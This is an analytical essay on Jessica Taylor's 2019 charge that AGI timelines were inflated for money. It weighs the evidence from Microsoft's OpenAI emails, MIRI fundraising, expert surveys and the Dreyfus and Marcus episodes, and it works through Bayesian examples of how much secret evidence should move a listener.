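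Taylor was more interested in the project's effect on American budgets. A group of American companies responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The Defense Department began a large program, usually called Strategic Computing, to develop intelligent systems such as self-driving tanks. In *The Next Generation Computer*, Donahue describes a decade of unprecedented investment in computing on both sides.

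The Times also reported that some American computer scientists said privately that their colleagues "did perhaps overstate the scope and threat" of the Japanese project to get more government support. This is the most direct evidence of conscious exaggeration in Taylor's essay, and she put it in bold, but it is secondhand, anonymous and qualified by "perhaps". A US policy paper from the program's early days, later posted online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), gives some independent support. It said the Japanese "may have done a great service" by focusing attention on the need for rapid advances in computing. Whoever wrote this obviously thought the rivalry was useful, but may also have thought it was real.

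Fear of Japan did help cause the American spending, as contemporaries said. The Times wrote that the Defense Department had acted "in part" to meet the Japanese challenge, so it may also have had military reasons that would have existed anyway. MCC is a weaker example of a fooled funder, since the companies were spending their own money on an industry they knew well. In both cases the alarming claim was that Japan would dominate the computer industry, which funders could believe without thinking that machines would soon match people at all intellectual work. Japan's ten-year schedule was part of an industrial plan meant mainly to overtake the Americans, so there is little reason to think that an early date for thinking machines produced the budget.

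The missile gap was a common American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range missiles than the United States. Taylor called it a lie by the Air Force. Air Force estimates were higher than those of the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, and satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles. The three services drew very different conclusions from scarce intelligence, which is good evidence that budgets influenced their estimates. It doesn't show that anyone lied, because motivated reasoning would produce the same pattern. The gap also wasn't the only reason for the American build-up, since the Kennedy administration settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew that the United States was ahead.

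### Why Microsoft paid for OpenAI

In 2021, when LessWrong's users were reviewing Taylor's essay, Ben Pace and a user called orthonormal disagreed over whether talk of AGI had driven Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the investment in the same month that Taylor's essay came out.

People in the 2019 debate had to argue without seeing what the buyers had written to one another. Since then, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft has made many of Microsoft's emails public, and the technology news site GeekWire has reviewed more than 200 of the documents. The record is partial because Musk's side selected the exhibits to support its case, but the executives were writing to one another and had no obvious reason to disguise their motives.

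Grand promises alone did not persuade Microsoft's executives. In August 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Microsoft for a huge amount of computing power to train a program to play the video game Dota 2. He told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, who worked on Microsoft's cloud business, found the cost prohibitive, and Microsoft declined. In early 2018 Harry Shum, the head of its AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year before and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, worried more that OpenAI would go to Amazon and criticise Microsoft when it left.

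By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind about the value of a deal. He told Nadella and Bill Gates in an email that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted to invest. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had also judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. Gates would have preferred to build the technology in-house. Hood pointed out that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make most of its money by selling it cloud computing.

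When the companies announced the investment, Altman said that creating AGI would be the most important technological development in human history. In the emails that GeekWire quoted, nobody at Microsoft gave a date for AGI or treated one as a reason to invest. The executives wrote about Google, Amazon, cloud revenue and a line of research. They kept thinking in these terms as the sums grew. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that planning documents from early 2023 set a target of a $92 billion return on an investment of about $13 billion.

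This supports Taylor's point about rivals better than her point about early dates. Fear of a rival clearly motivated Microsoft's funding, although that fear came from Microsoft's own comparison with Google. Talk of AGI may still have mattered indirectly, by attracting the researchers whose work Scott and Nadella wanted.

It is harder to tell whether a near date helped bring about Google's purchase of DeepMind. The company's stated aim was AGI, and one of its founders, Shane Legg, had publicly given even odds of reaching it by 2028. But DeepMind also had a program that had learned to play several Atari games from the images on the screen, which could also explain the purchase.

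### Research on AI hype

Later academic work on hype mostly agrees with Taylor about incentives. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argued that AI researchers face what an earlier writer had called a "novelty trap". Money is plentiful, with private investment in AI 18 times as high in 2022 as in 2013, but investors expect quick returns. Researchers therefore gain by exaggerating the speed and originality of their work and playing down problems with safety and reliability.

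Most of Thais's examples concern products. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on an image-recognition test and used exaggerated results in its marketing, and Elon Musk said in 2015 that self-driving was almost a solved problem. These examples show that companies overstate what their systems can do, and Musk's is close to a prediction about timing, but neither shows that researchers who gave earlier dates for AGI got more money.

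In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) defined "deep hype" as overpromising about a transformation so large, and so indefinitely far ahead, that nobody can check the promise in the present. He says AGI's promoters call it imminent when they want investment or light regulation, and distant when someone might hold them to a deadline. This fits the earlier point about the ideal date for fundraising. Taylor's unnamed organisation had given itself 20 years, long enough for most donors to have turned to other causes.

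Belsunces Gonçalves also wrote that shifting dates often reflect funding cycles, but his evidence is weak. He listed forecasts that Legg, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind made between 2011 and 2025. Four people with different views will give different dates whether or not they need money. A proper test would track whether each person's dates moved earlier just before they raised money and later afterwards. It would also have to account for real progress, since a company that has just built a better model has good reason both to shorten its forecast and to look for investors.

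### Donors and recruits in AI safety

Sarah Constantin, whose arguments against short timelines Arnold had cited, pointed out in the discussion of Taylor's essay that nonprofits and academics, as well as companies and laboratory heads, can gain from alarm about AI. A charity that works to prevent a disaster has a more urgent appeal if the disaster is near. This matters for Taylor's charge because MIRI had no product to sell and could not benefit from AGI hype in the way OpenAI could.

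The public evidence on donations is thin, and most of it comes from MIRI's yearly fundraisers.

| Year | Raised | Target | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.5 million | – | Staff had announced a move towards earlier dates in April; cryptocurrency prices were high |
| 2018 | about $950,000 | $500,000, with a stretch target of $1.2 million | MIRI had just announced that it would keep most research private |
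| 2019 | about $601,000 | $1 million | No single gift exceeded $100,000 |

The first row fits the theory that early dates bring in money, but the next two don't, because donations fell by about three quarters in two years even though MIRI had not gone back to later dates. Both observations are weak evidence because other things were changing at the same time. Cryptocurrency holders were unusually rich in 2017, and according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) they supplied only about 6 percent of the next year's total. One to four large donors also tend to determine how well a fundraiser does. These campaigns were only part of MIRI's income, since it expected to spend more than $5.5 million in 2019.

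MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* listed eight possible reasons for the disappointing result, without trying to rank them. One was secrecy. Several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy of keeping research private, or that they couldn't compare MIRI with other charities without more published work. Secrecy was therefore a reason not to give for at least some of MIRI's donors, whereas Taylor's story suggests that it helps protect an organisation's funding. A large funder that can ask for a private briefing might react differently.

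Another reason on the list is more directly related to dates. When supporters asked whether to donate immediately or wait, MIRI had tended to tell them that money now was worth more than money later. MIRI thought this advice had plausibly led some of them to give in 2017 and 2018 instead of later. A belief that AGI is near is an obvious reason to give such advice, though not the only one. If so, urgency brought in money sooner but not necessarily more of it, and anyone who looked only at 2017 would have overestimated the effect.

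MIRI did not hold another fundraiser until 2025. That year it raised $3.4 million, the most in its history, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. By then far more people thought AGI was close, but they had also seen six more years of progress in AI, and a single funder provided nearly half of the total as matching money.

There is even less evidence about recruits. In its appeal for the 2019 campaign, MIRI (2019) told donors that their support had helped it double its research team in two years. MIRI also suggested that donations might have fallen partly because some former donors had gone to work on these problems themselves. Critch's career advice relied on the possibility of early AGI.

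It is hard to tell whether such appeals worked. Someone who, like Arnold, takes much of their estimate from people they respect might join the community for other reasons, adopt its dates afterwards, and then look just like someone an early date had drawn in. Telling the two apart would have required asking newcomers for their timelines before they joined and again a year or two later.

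## Do the pressures on forecasters favour early dates on balance?

An early date can impress investors but embarrass the forecaster in front of colleagues. Taylor wrote mostly about the pressures to say that AGI is near. Several of her critics agreed that these pressures existed, but objected that she had not weighed them against the pressures to say that AGI is far away, so she could not know which way forecasts leaned overall.

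### Alexander's symmetry argument

Scott Alexander made the objection with an analogy. Many Americans support the Democratic Party because their families did, or because they saw its campaign advertisements. Someone could document this and call the party a scam that duped Americans into believing in it. But similar influences turn other people into Republicans, and an author who ignored those influences, and so never estimated which side's were stronger, would have explained very little about American politics.

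Alexander then appealed to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, under which evidence should change a reader's mind only if it is more probable when a claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a capable writer would have a 95 percent chance of producing a persuasive essay about pressures towards early dates if those pressures were stronger than the opposing ones, and a 90 percent chance if they were weaker. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is then about 1.06, so a reader who started at 50 percent should end up at about 51.

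Taylor replied that courts don't refuse to hear cases just because a lawyer can argue for anything, since some cases turn out stronger than others. She did not think she could have written an equally compelling essay about biases towards late dates without lying, and perhaps not even then. In effect she was disputing the 90 percent. If her essay had only a 30 percent chance of being persuasive in a world where the pressures favoured late dates, the same reader should move from 50 percent to 76 percent.

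She also pointed out that finding a new pressure does not remove the old ones, which is true but doesn't show whether the pressures favour early or late dates on balance. If a funder pushes someone's forecast five years earlier and colleagues push it eight years later, the forecast ends up three years too late, although the funder's influence was real. Her comparison with a court has a similar weakness, since a court hears the defence before it gives a verdict.

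Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers on what they would feel uncomfortable saying. A good version would ask each researcher for a private estimate, then ask how they would feel about stating it to an employer, a grant committee or a journalist. If people who expected AGI in 15 years were much more nervous than people who expected it in 80, that would be evidence of pressure towards late dates, at least in public statements. The survey would be worse at detecting the motivated reasoning that Taylor mainly had in mind. Someone whose estimate has gradually moved to match their colleagues' would feel no discomfort, and the survey would miss people who left the field because they disagreed with it.

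### Reasons to say that AGI is far away

In a comment, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit sketched the essay that Taylor thought she could not have written, giving several reasons why people working on AI might resist early dates. Talk of imminent AGI could alarm the public and bring regulation. It could also make researchers sound like doomsayers and force them to consider their responsibility for what they were building, when most would rather work on technical problems. He thought the most convenient position was that AGI was very far away but narrow AI would transform the world, since this made the work important without raising awkward questions. Microsoft's emails about OpenAI fit that suggestion, because the executives found plenty of reasons to invest without mentioning a date for AGI.

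Kulveit claimed only that it was unclear how the incentives added up, not that the pressures towards late dates were stronger. Like Taylor's list, his shows that motives exist but does not measure their strength. But he quickly wrote a plausible list, which counts against Taylor's claim that making the opposite case would require lying.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that long timelines were the dominant view in the AI community and that people associated short ones with hype. She said researchers remembered the AI winters and saw long timelines as "more scientifically respectable". Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, reported that critics of deep learning and of short timelines generally did well in the field, while academics and most of industry thought much less of people who expected AGI within 20 years.

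Krakovna supported her account with public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, and by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. LeCun told audiences that "we're very far from building truly intelligent machines" and that winning at Go was no step towards it. Brooks predicted 2300, according to McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*, which also lists Hinton and Demis Hassabis among the doubters. Hassabis ran DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI, and might have been expected to predict an early date. But Google owned DeepMind by then, so he no longer had to persuade investors to back a start-up.

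Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of suffering on a vast scale, had the same impression of the field in *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018). He found that machine learning researchers mostly dismissed the idea of AGI within ten years, "to the point of not even seriously engaging with it". But he also noted that in some surveys researchers gave that outcome a probability too large to ignore. If both observations are right, researchers were more open to early AGI on a questionnaire than in conversation, as one would expect if their colleagues looked down on the idea. Another explanation is that people who dismiss AGI don't answer surveys about it. Baumann had no reason to exaggerate the resistance to short timelines, since he agreed with the researchers who dismissed them and put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1 or 2 percent.

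Sarah Constantin thought AI professionals were trying to manage a cycle of hype. By her account, they knew around 2013 that deep learning was useful for certain jobs. By about 2015 the public thought it was wonderful in every way, and by 2019 people were starting to want to nationalise or ban it. Professionals like her, who used it for limited applications, expected public opinion to crash and funding for legitimate research to fall with it. They therefore had reason to sound modest even while they benefited from the excitement. The pressure can also change direction over time, because a bold prediction is most useful while enthusiasm is growing and most dangerous when people expect a collapse.

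Taylor granted that some pressure favoured late dates, and another commenter described one that her own essay illustrated. She had written that she might not have published if she had found the technical case for early AGI convincing. If everyone did the same, people would publish arguments for late dates but not for early ones, and the public discussion would favour late dates regardless of what people said in private.

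People also tend to notice the pressures against their own views. Taylor had favoured late dates at an institute whose staff were moving towards early ones. Krakovna and Christiano took early AGI seriously in a profession that mostly did not. All three may have described their own surroundings accurately.

### Hubert Dreyfus and the founders of AI

Taylor also argued that the AI field punishes people who say AGI is not near, citing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a historical example. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired Dreyfus to assess its AI work, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey 2001), and he wrote a scathing report.

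Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, started from four predictions that Simon had made in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus reported that the chess program written by Newell, Simon and a colleague played "poor but legal chess" and in October 1960 lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Meanwhile, other writers had begun to describe chess programs as good players. In geometry, a leading scientist had praised a program for finding a proof that mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

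He found the same pattern in machine translation, on which five American government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years. Researchers had solved many easy problems quickly and concluded that a working system was close, but the few problems that remained were hard. This is good evidence that, in the early decades of AI, leading researchers gave dates that were much too early and others repeated and exaggerated their claims.

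AI researchers did not take Dreyfus's criticism well. He recalled that his AI colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist there, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public because he thought the others were behaving childishly. Simon called Dreyfus's paper garbage and resented that it appeared under RAND's name. Seymour Papert, another AI researcher at the institute, arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program, which beat him.

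In Taylor's account, AI researchers shunned Dreyfus for a modest claim that turned out to be right: that the techniques popular at the time were insufficient for AGI. A commenter on her essay objected that Dreyfus had claimed more than this. The commenter quoted his abstract, which said that two of the four types of intelligent activity were beyond digital computers altogether, and that significant progress there "must await computers of an entirely different sort". On the commenter's reading, the researchers were reacting partly to a sweeping claim about what computers could never do.

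Both claims are in the paper. Dreyfus was right about Simon's deadline, since no computer beat the world chess champion until 1997. His broader claim looked much weaker by 2019, because programs on digital computers had beaten the best players at chess and Go and could translate well enough for everyday use. His tone also explains some of the hostility. He had compared the field to alchemy and its publications to the fog secreted by a mythical beast. Simon told him that people bitten by his "sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back.

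The field did take notice of Dreyfus. RAND published his paper, although the man who had hired him disliked its conclusions, and Papert wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. One chapter of the draft reply, headed "Liars?", considers whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties and whether he had implied that his chess prediction was nearly fulfilled. The episode supports Taylor's account of the 1960s, when the leaders of AI had staked their reputations on early dates. It reveals little about the field 50 years later, when its most famous members were publicly saying that AGI was far away.

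### Gary Marcus on Twitter

Taylor's recent example was Gary Marcus. In late 2018 Bengio told Technology Review that deep learning needed to be extended so that it could reason, learn about causes and explore the world. Marcus posted the passage on Twitter and said it was similar to what he had been saying since 2012. Zachary Lipton, a professor of machine learning, answered, "Saying it louder ≠ saying it first." Others complained that Marcus criticised without offering solutions, or that he took his criticisms to the press rather than to scientific conferences. Taylor concluded that the critics were admitting Marcus was correct while attacking him for saying so.

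Marcus wrote in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, a 2018 essay for the magazine Nautilus, that LeCun had falsely accused him of hating deep learning and had denied his right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms himself. Marcus thought researchers habitually described the method's strengths and left out its limits. He cited a 2015 survey article in Nature by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, which in his view contained almost nothing about what deep learning could not do.

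Lipton replied courteously in the comments on Taylor's essay. He agreed with many of her points but said she had quoted him slightly out of context. He and Marcus were friends who often argued, and Lipton regularly objected that Marcus was too optimistic about AGI arriving fairly soon. Lipton was considerably more sceptical. He had also helped with *Deep Learning*, Marcus's main critique of the method, in which Marcus listed ten concerns and thanked Lipton for his comments. Taylor had therefore presented Lipton as a defender of early AGI, although he thought it was further off than Marcus did.

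Christiano thought the quarrel was about credit. He read Marcus's tweet as "I told you so", and Marcus confirmed this later in the thread by saying that he had made the point first. The tweet contained little technical argument, so Christiano was not surprised that people responded to the claim of priority. He found two more incidents in a longer article in which Marcus described how people had treated him. In one, LeCun challenged Marcus to stop making a career of criticising deep learning without proposing practical alternatives, which is close to what Taylor alleged. LeCun then added that people were free to criticise without an alternative, but could not get credit for a solution without proposing one.

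Taylor added a note to the essay admitting that she had phrased the sentence about Lipton badly, since he publicly agreed with Marcus about reasoning, and directing readers to his reply. But she still defended her argument. When a commenter suggested that researchers were annoyed with Marcus for implying that anyone serious thought AGI was close, she answered that this looked like a dishonest switch, in which people say or imply that something is true and then, when a critic denies it, say that everybody knew it was false. She said that plenty of people clearly did believe AGI was close.

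She had a point about outsiders. If specialists know a method's limits but scold the person who explains them to the public, investors and readers may stay too optimistic even if the specialists' own forecasts are sober. Alexander, a psychiatrist, thought members of a field could have innocent reasons to prefer settling their disagreements internally. Constantin replied that telling newspapers the truth about the side effects of psychiatric drugs threatens psychiatrists' standing more than it threatens public understanding.

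Still, the exchange is poor evidence of pressure towards early dates. Bengio had made much the same points as Marcus about deep learning's limits, and nobody in Taylor's account attacked him for it. A year earlier, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had agreed at a conference in Montreal that deep learning research was no longer on the fast track (Han, 2018, *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*). Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising AI safety research, accepted Taylor's argument about incentives and thought it held "quite strongly" in practice, but he did not think the field's treatment of critics showed a bias towards short timelines.

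### Where the 73 percent came from

Taylor told Alexander that she had cited the survey, in which 73 percent of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, to show that the pressures were having large effects on the world and were not a niche concern. Christiano said he was willing to bet against the survey. He thought the white paper behind it gave few details, and the whole project seemed to him designed to make AI look like a big deal soon. The result also did not match his experience of people who might count as technology executives.

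The source is almost certainly a white paper by Edelman (2019), which gives the same percentage for the same group and the same ten-year period. Edelman called itself a "leading global communications marketing firm" in its announcement of the results, *Respondents See Benefits but Think AI Will Benefit the Wealthy* (2019). The firm surveyed 300 people in technology roles and 1,000 other American adults in the summer of 2018.

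Edelman explained the term "the singularity" and then asked respondents when it would arrive, rather than asking about AGI in Taylor's sense. Respondents could choose "any day now", within the next five years, within the next ten years, later, or never.

Edelman defined the singularity as the point at which "AI-assisted machines surpass human intelligence". One could reasonably think that a calculator or a chess program had already partly met that description. The 73 percent combines the first three answers, and nearly half of the technology group chose one of the first two. At least 12 percent must have chosen "any day now", an answer that hardly any AI researcher would have defended in 2018. Taylor's switch from the singularity to AGI follows Edelman's conclusion, which treats the two terms as synonyms.

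The word "executives" also overstates the group's seniority. Half were middle managers with titles such as director or senior manager, and 15 percent were chief executives, presidents or other top officers. Only 41 percent of the group identified neural networks as a technology that uses AI, and Edelman's staff remarked that even these respondents' knowledge might be limited. Edelman also disqualified anyone who was among the last to try new technology, which removed some of the people most likely to doubt the singularity.

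The most telling comparison is with the general public, 61 percent of whom expected the singularity within ten years. They weren't raising money for AI, and most had no professional reason to favour an early date. A study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019), then at Oxford, found that Americans gave high-level machine intelligence a 54 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If the public was nearly as optimistic as the technology managers, the managers' incentives can explain only a small part of their answer. The survey can't show whether publicity from people who did have incentives misled both groups, as Taylor suspected, or whether the question was vague and the respondents had rarely thought about the subject.

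### What surveys and old predictions add

Surveys from the decade before the essay allow a rough comparison between groups of researchers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Over 40 percent of the 170 responses came from attendees of two AGI conferences, who gave the earliest dates. Other organisers polled their own audiences. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about AI forecasts, describes a poll of people who had attended an AGI conference in 2011, and Future Timeline (2018) reported one from a conference on human-level AI.

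Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of mainstream researchers, which Yudkowsky cited in his fire alarm essay. Its respondents had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015.

| Who answered | When | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference attendees (60 of more than 200) | 2011 | Nearly half expected AGI before 2030 | AI Impacts |
| AGI conference attendees | 2012–13 | 50% chance by 2040 (median) | Müller and Bostrom |
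| Most-cited AI researchers | 2012–13 | 50% chance by 2050 (median) | Müller and Bostrom |
| Machine learning authors (352) | 2016 | 50% chance by about 2060 | Grace and colleagues |
| Human-level AI conference attendees | 2018 | Nearly 40% expected AGI in 5 to 10 years, and another 28% within 20 | Future Timeline |
| Technology managers (300) | 2018 | 73% expected the singularity within 10 years | Edelman |

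AGI specialists gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, but the size of the gap depends on the comparison. When Müller and Bostrom put the same question to both groups, the medians were ten years apart. Comparing the conference polls with the 2016 survey makes the gap look like several decades, but the pollsters worded their questions differently and the conference audiences had chosen to answer.

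Other differences were just as large. In the 2016 survey, Asian researchers expected AGI in 30 years and North Americans in 74, according to AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen*. If money from Silicon Valley made people say AGI was near, North Americans would probably have given the earlier date. The survey's answers about tasks also differed from its answers about occupations, which makes it hard to treat any of these medians as a settled belief that incentives could have shifted by a known amount.

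The gap between specialists and other researchers has at least three possible explanations. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to specialise in it, as Baumann pointed out about effective altruists who spend years thinking about timelines. Specialists may know something that their colleagues don't. Or the pressures Taylor described may have shifted specialists' estimates after they entered the field. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record how people came to their beliefs.

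Some old predictions can already be checked because their dates have passed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala found little difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, or between predictions that had already failed and those that were still open. They also found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age.

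A preference for dates about 20 years away, decade after decade, suggests that people were not working from evidence about AI, because the expected wait should have changed as the evidence did. Twenty years is also in the best range for fundraising, but amateurs with nothing to sell gave similar dates. A simpler explanation is that 20 years feels like a natural distance for something that seems possible but that nobody knows how to build. People who expect nothing for a century also have less reason to publish a prediction, so published predictions will include too many early dates even if nobody has distorted their own.

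Failed predictions do not by themselves show that forecasters favour early dates. Every prediction whose date had passed by 2019 was too early, but this was inevitable because AGI had not arrived. A prediction of AGI in 2100 can be shown to be too late only once AGI arrives. Until then, a count of failed predictions will include only those that were too early, even if forecasters guess too late just as often.

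### Different groups, different directions

The case for a bias towards early dates is strongest for the founders of AI. Simon and others set ten-year deadlines, missed them and treated their main critic badly. The case is also fairly good for companies and projects seeking large sums, since they gain directly from a promising schedule. However, most of the evidence about them concerns exaggeration about technology in general.

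For academic machine learning between about 2016 and 2019, the evidence leans towards the pressures favouring later dates. Krakovna and Christiano, who worked in the field, held this view, and Baumann reached a similar one although he doubted short timelines himself. The best-known researchers publicly put AGI far in the future and lost no standing by it. This evidence concerns what people could comfortably say, and researchers' private estimates may still have been too early or too late.

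The general public and the technology managers gave very early dates, but confusion about the question seems to explain this more than rewards do.

The AI safety community is the hardest group to judge, and the one Taylor knew best. People joined it partly because they thought AGI might come soon. Within the community, an early date made the work more urgent and matched what respected friends believed. But it could also make a researcher look foolish to the machine learning professors whose cooperation the community wanted, and critics later accused Open Philanthropy of favouring late dates. These pressures could have made members too confident about early AGI in private and too cautious about it in public. That would fit the recollections of private talk at MIRI, but nobody recorded enough private estimates at the time to test it.

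## How far should a claim with secret evidence move a listener?

Taylor's colleague called the unnamed organisation's story a really good lie because nobody could disprove it. A liar might choose such a story for that reason, but that doesn't make it false. If a friend says she dreamed about a horse last night, nobody can check, but most people would believe her because she has nothing to gain by lying. They would doubt her more if she were selling a book of prophetic dreams.

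As with Taylor's essay, how far a claim should move a listener depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often people make the claim when it is true than when it is false. Secrecy lowers this ratio because the risk of getting caught stops some people from making false claims, and most of that risk disappears when nobody else can see the evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an organisation has strong secret evidence that AGI is near. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that it will announce a short timeline. If it doesn't, the chance is 25 percent, since its staff might exaggerate or sincerely read too much into weak evidence.

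Imagine 100 organisations like this one. Twenty have strong evidence, and ten of those announce a short timeline. The other 80 have no such evidence, but 20 of them make the same announcement. Only ten of the 30 announcements come from organisations with strong evidence, so hearing one should raise a listener's estimate that the organisation has such evidence from 20 to 33 percent.

Incentives to exaggerate mainly affect the 80 organisations without strong evidence. If money and attention lead 40 of them to make the announcement, ten of the 50 announcements will have strong evidence behind them. The listener should then stay at 20 percent. The table gives the results for other assumptions, always starting from 20 percent.

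| Chance of announcing with strong evidence | Chance of announcing without it | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| 50% | 25% | 2 | 33% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 11% |

In the last row, the announcement counts against the organisation. This could happen if groups with real evidence preferred to keep quiet while groups without it liked to advertise. This is plausible, since the hosts of the private talk in 2018 reportedly demanded confidentiality even about taking short timelines seriously.

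Taylor's colleague could be right about the most likely explanation even if the announcement is evidence in the organisation's favour. If a listener starts at 20 percent, a likelihood ratio of 2 moves them towards believing the organisation, but they still think it twice as likely that the strong evidence does not exist. The ratio would have to exceed 4 before the listener thought the evidence probably existed. Taylor rated private information of this kind "unlikely, but possible". If that meant 5 percent, a ratio of 2 would raise her estimate only to about 10 percent. But the calculation doesn't separate honest mistakes from lies, because "no strong evidence" covers both.

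Believing that an organisation has strong evidence is also different from believing that AGI is near. Suppose the listener would put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 80 percent if the evidence exists and 30 percent if it doesn't. The announcement raises their overall estimate only modestly, from 40 percent to about 47 percent, though it may have sounded alarming.

These inputs are invented, and nobody in the debate had measured them. They still help locate the disagreement, because Taylor and her critics differed mostly over how many groups without good evidence would make the same announcement. The history of fundraising for large projects suggests the number is not small. But some of MIRI's donors gave less because of its secrecy, so claiming to have secret reasons doesn't always help raise money.

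### Silence and hidden projects

In the example, 70 organisations make no announcement, and ten of them have strong evidence. A listener who hears nothing from an organisation should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it has strong evidence from 20 percent to about 14 percent. The listener cannot consistently treat an announcement as a sign that an organisation has found something and silence as a sign that it is hiding something, because if one raises the estimate, the other has to lower it.

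In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, Arnold pointed out that companies don't share everything they are working on, and that DeepMind and others probably had projects that nobody outside knew about. He thought this should push people to expect more progress than they intuitively would.

Hearing that companies have unpublished projects is a fair correction for a listener who had assumed they published everything. But companies had kept projects private for years, so anyone who forecast from the pace of their past announcements had already allowed for hidden work, unless the companies were becoming more secretive. Hidden projects also include failures, which companies have less reason to announce. Arnold's remark that DeepMind's last couple of announcements had surprised many people was better evidence, since repeated surprises in one direction suggest that expectations were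 too low.

### What secrecy costs an honest group

Ben Pace described a similar problem with private evidence in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, though the subject was meditation and self-improvement. One of CFAR's co-founders had said that a mental technique had changed his life. A colleague asked for evidence that a third party could verify, citing a "lemons problem". The phrase comes from the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay full price for a good one, so the owners of good cars lose out along with everyone else.

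An organisation with excellent secret evidence about AGI is like the owner of a good used car that buyers can't inspect. Listeners should discount its claim because organisations without such evidence could say the same thing, and doing so doesn't amount to calling it dishonest. The organisation can try to stand out by making a sacrifice, such as turning down money or advising its staff not to save for retirement. That would help listeners distinguish it from liars, but not from a group that was sincere and wrong, which would make the same sacrifice.

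Pace added that being open to checking is often one of the main ways people learn whether their own findings are true. Secret evidence is therefore weaker even when everyone is honest. An outside expert might notice within an hour that a promising result depends on a bug, but people who keep the result secret never hear from that expert. They may sincerely report strong evidence that would not have held up if published.

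### Taylor's essay under the same test

Alexander's version of the rule was that readers should not change their minds in response to information they could get whether or not a hypothesis was true. Taken literally, this is too strict, because information is worthless as evidence only if it is *equally* likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. The organisations in the example could announce a short timeline with or without good evidence, yet the listener still moved from 20 percent to 33 percent after the announcement. Taylor's colleague made much the same mistake when he assumed that a claim that could be made falsely probably had been.

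Alexander avoids that mistake when he points out that Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay for the other side. But readers can learn from an essay's facts as well as from its existence, and Taylor's facts are better evidence on some questions than on others.

Readers could not check her most important facts. She didn't name the organisation, the colleague who called its story a lie, or the "well-reputed person" who had discouraged her from writing. Readers still had good reason to believe that the discouraging conversation took place, because people seldom invent such things under their own names in front of former colleagues, and Pace later reported that many well-informed people gave similar advice.

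The conversation is much weaker evidence that people were inflating their forecasts. Someone in an honest community who feared that technical discussion would speed up AGI might have given her the same advice. If she had a 60 percent chance of hearing it in a community with inflated forecasts and a 50 percent chance in one without, a reader who started at even odds should end up about 55 percent confident that people were inflating their forecasts.

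Another commenter considered why so many readers found her examples unconvincing. One possibility was that she had left out some of the reasoning that persuaded her, perhaps for lack of time or for strategic reasons. If so, she should not expect readers who had not seen that reasoning to agree. She would then be in roughly the same position as the organisation she criticised, asking people to accept a conclusion while keeping part of the case private.

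The commenter also considered that the published examples might really have convinced Taylor, and that her readers started from different assumptions. In that case, the commenter thought, she should take their disagreement as a sign that she might be wrong, provided she considered them rational and honest. Taylor could answer that many of her readers belonged to the community whose motives she was questioning. That is a reason to give their disagreement less weight, but if she gave it none, no response from them could count against her view.

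Paul Christiano took a position between Taylor and the people she criticised. He disputed much of her evidence but agreed that most people should form their views mainly from public information, without giving much weight to supposed secrets. He also thought it healthy to be sceptical when people claim to have secret information that their own work is very important. This fits the arithmetic, because a secret claim deserves some weight, but for most listeners the likelihood ratio will be small and very uncertain, while they can examine a public argument step by step.

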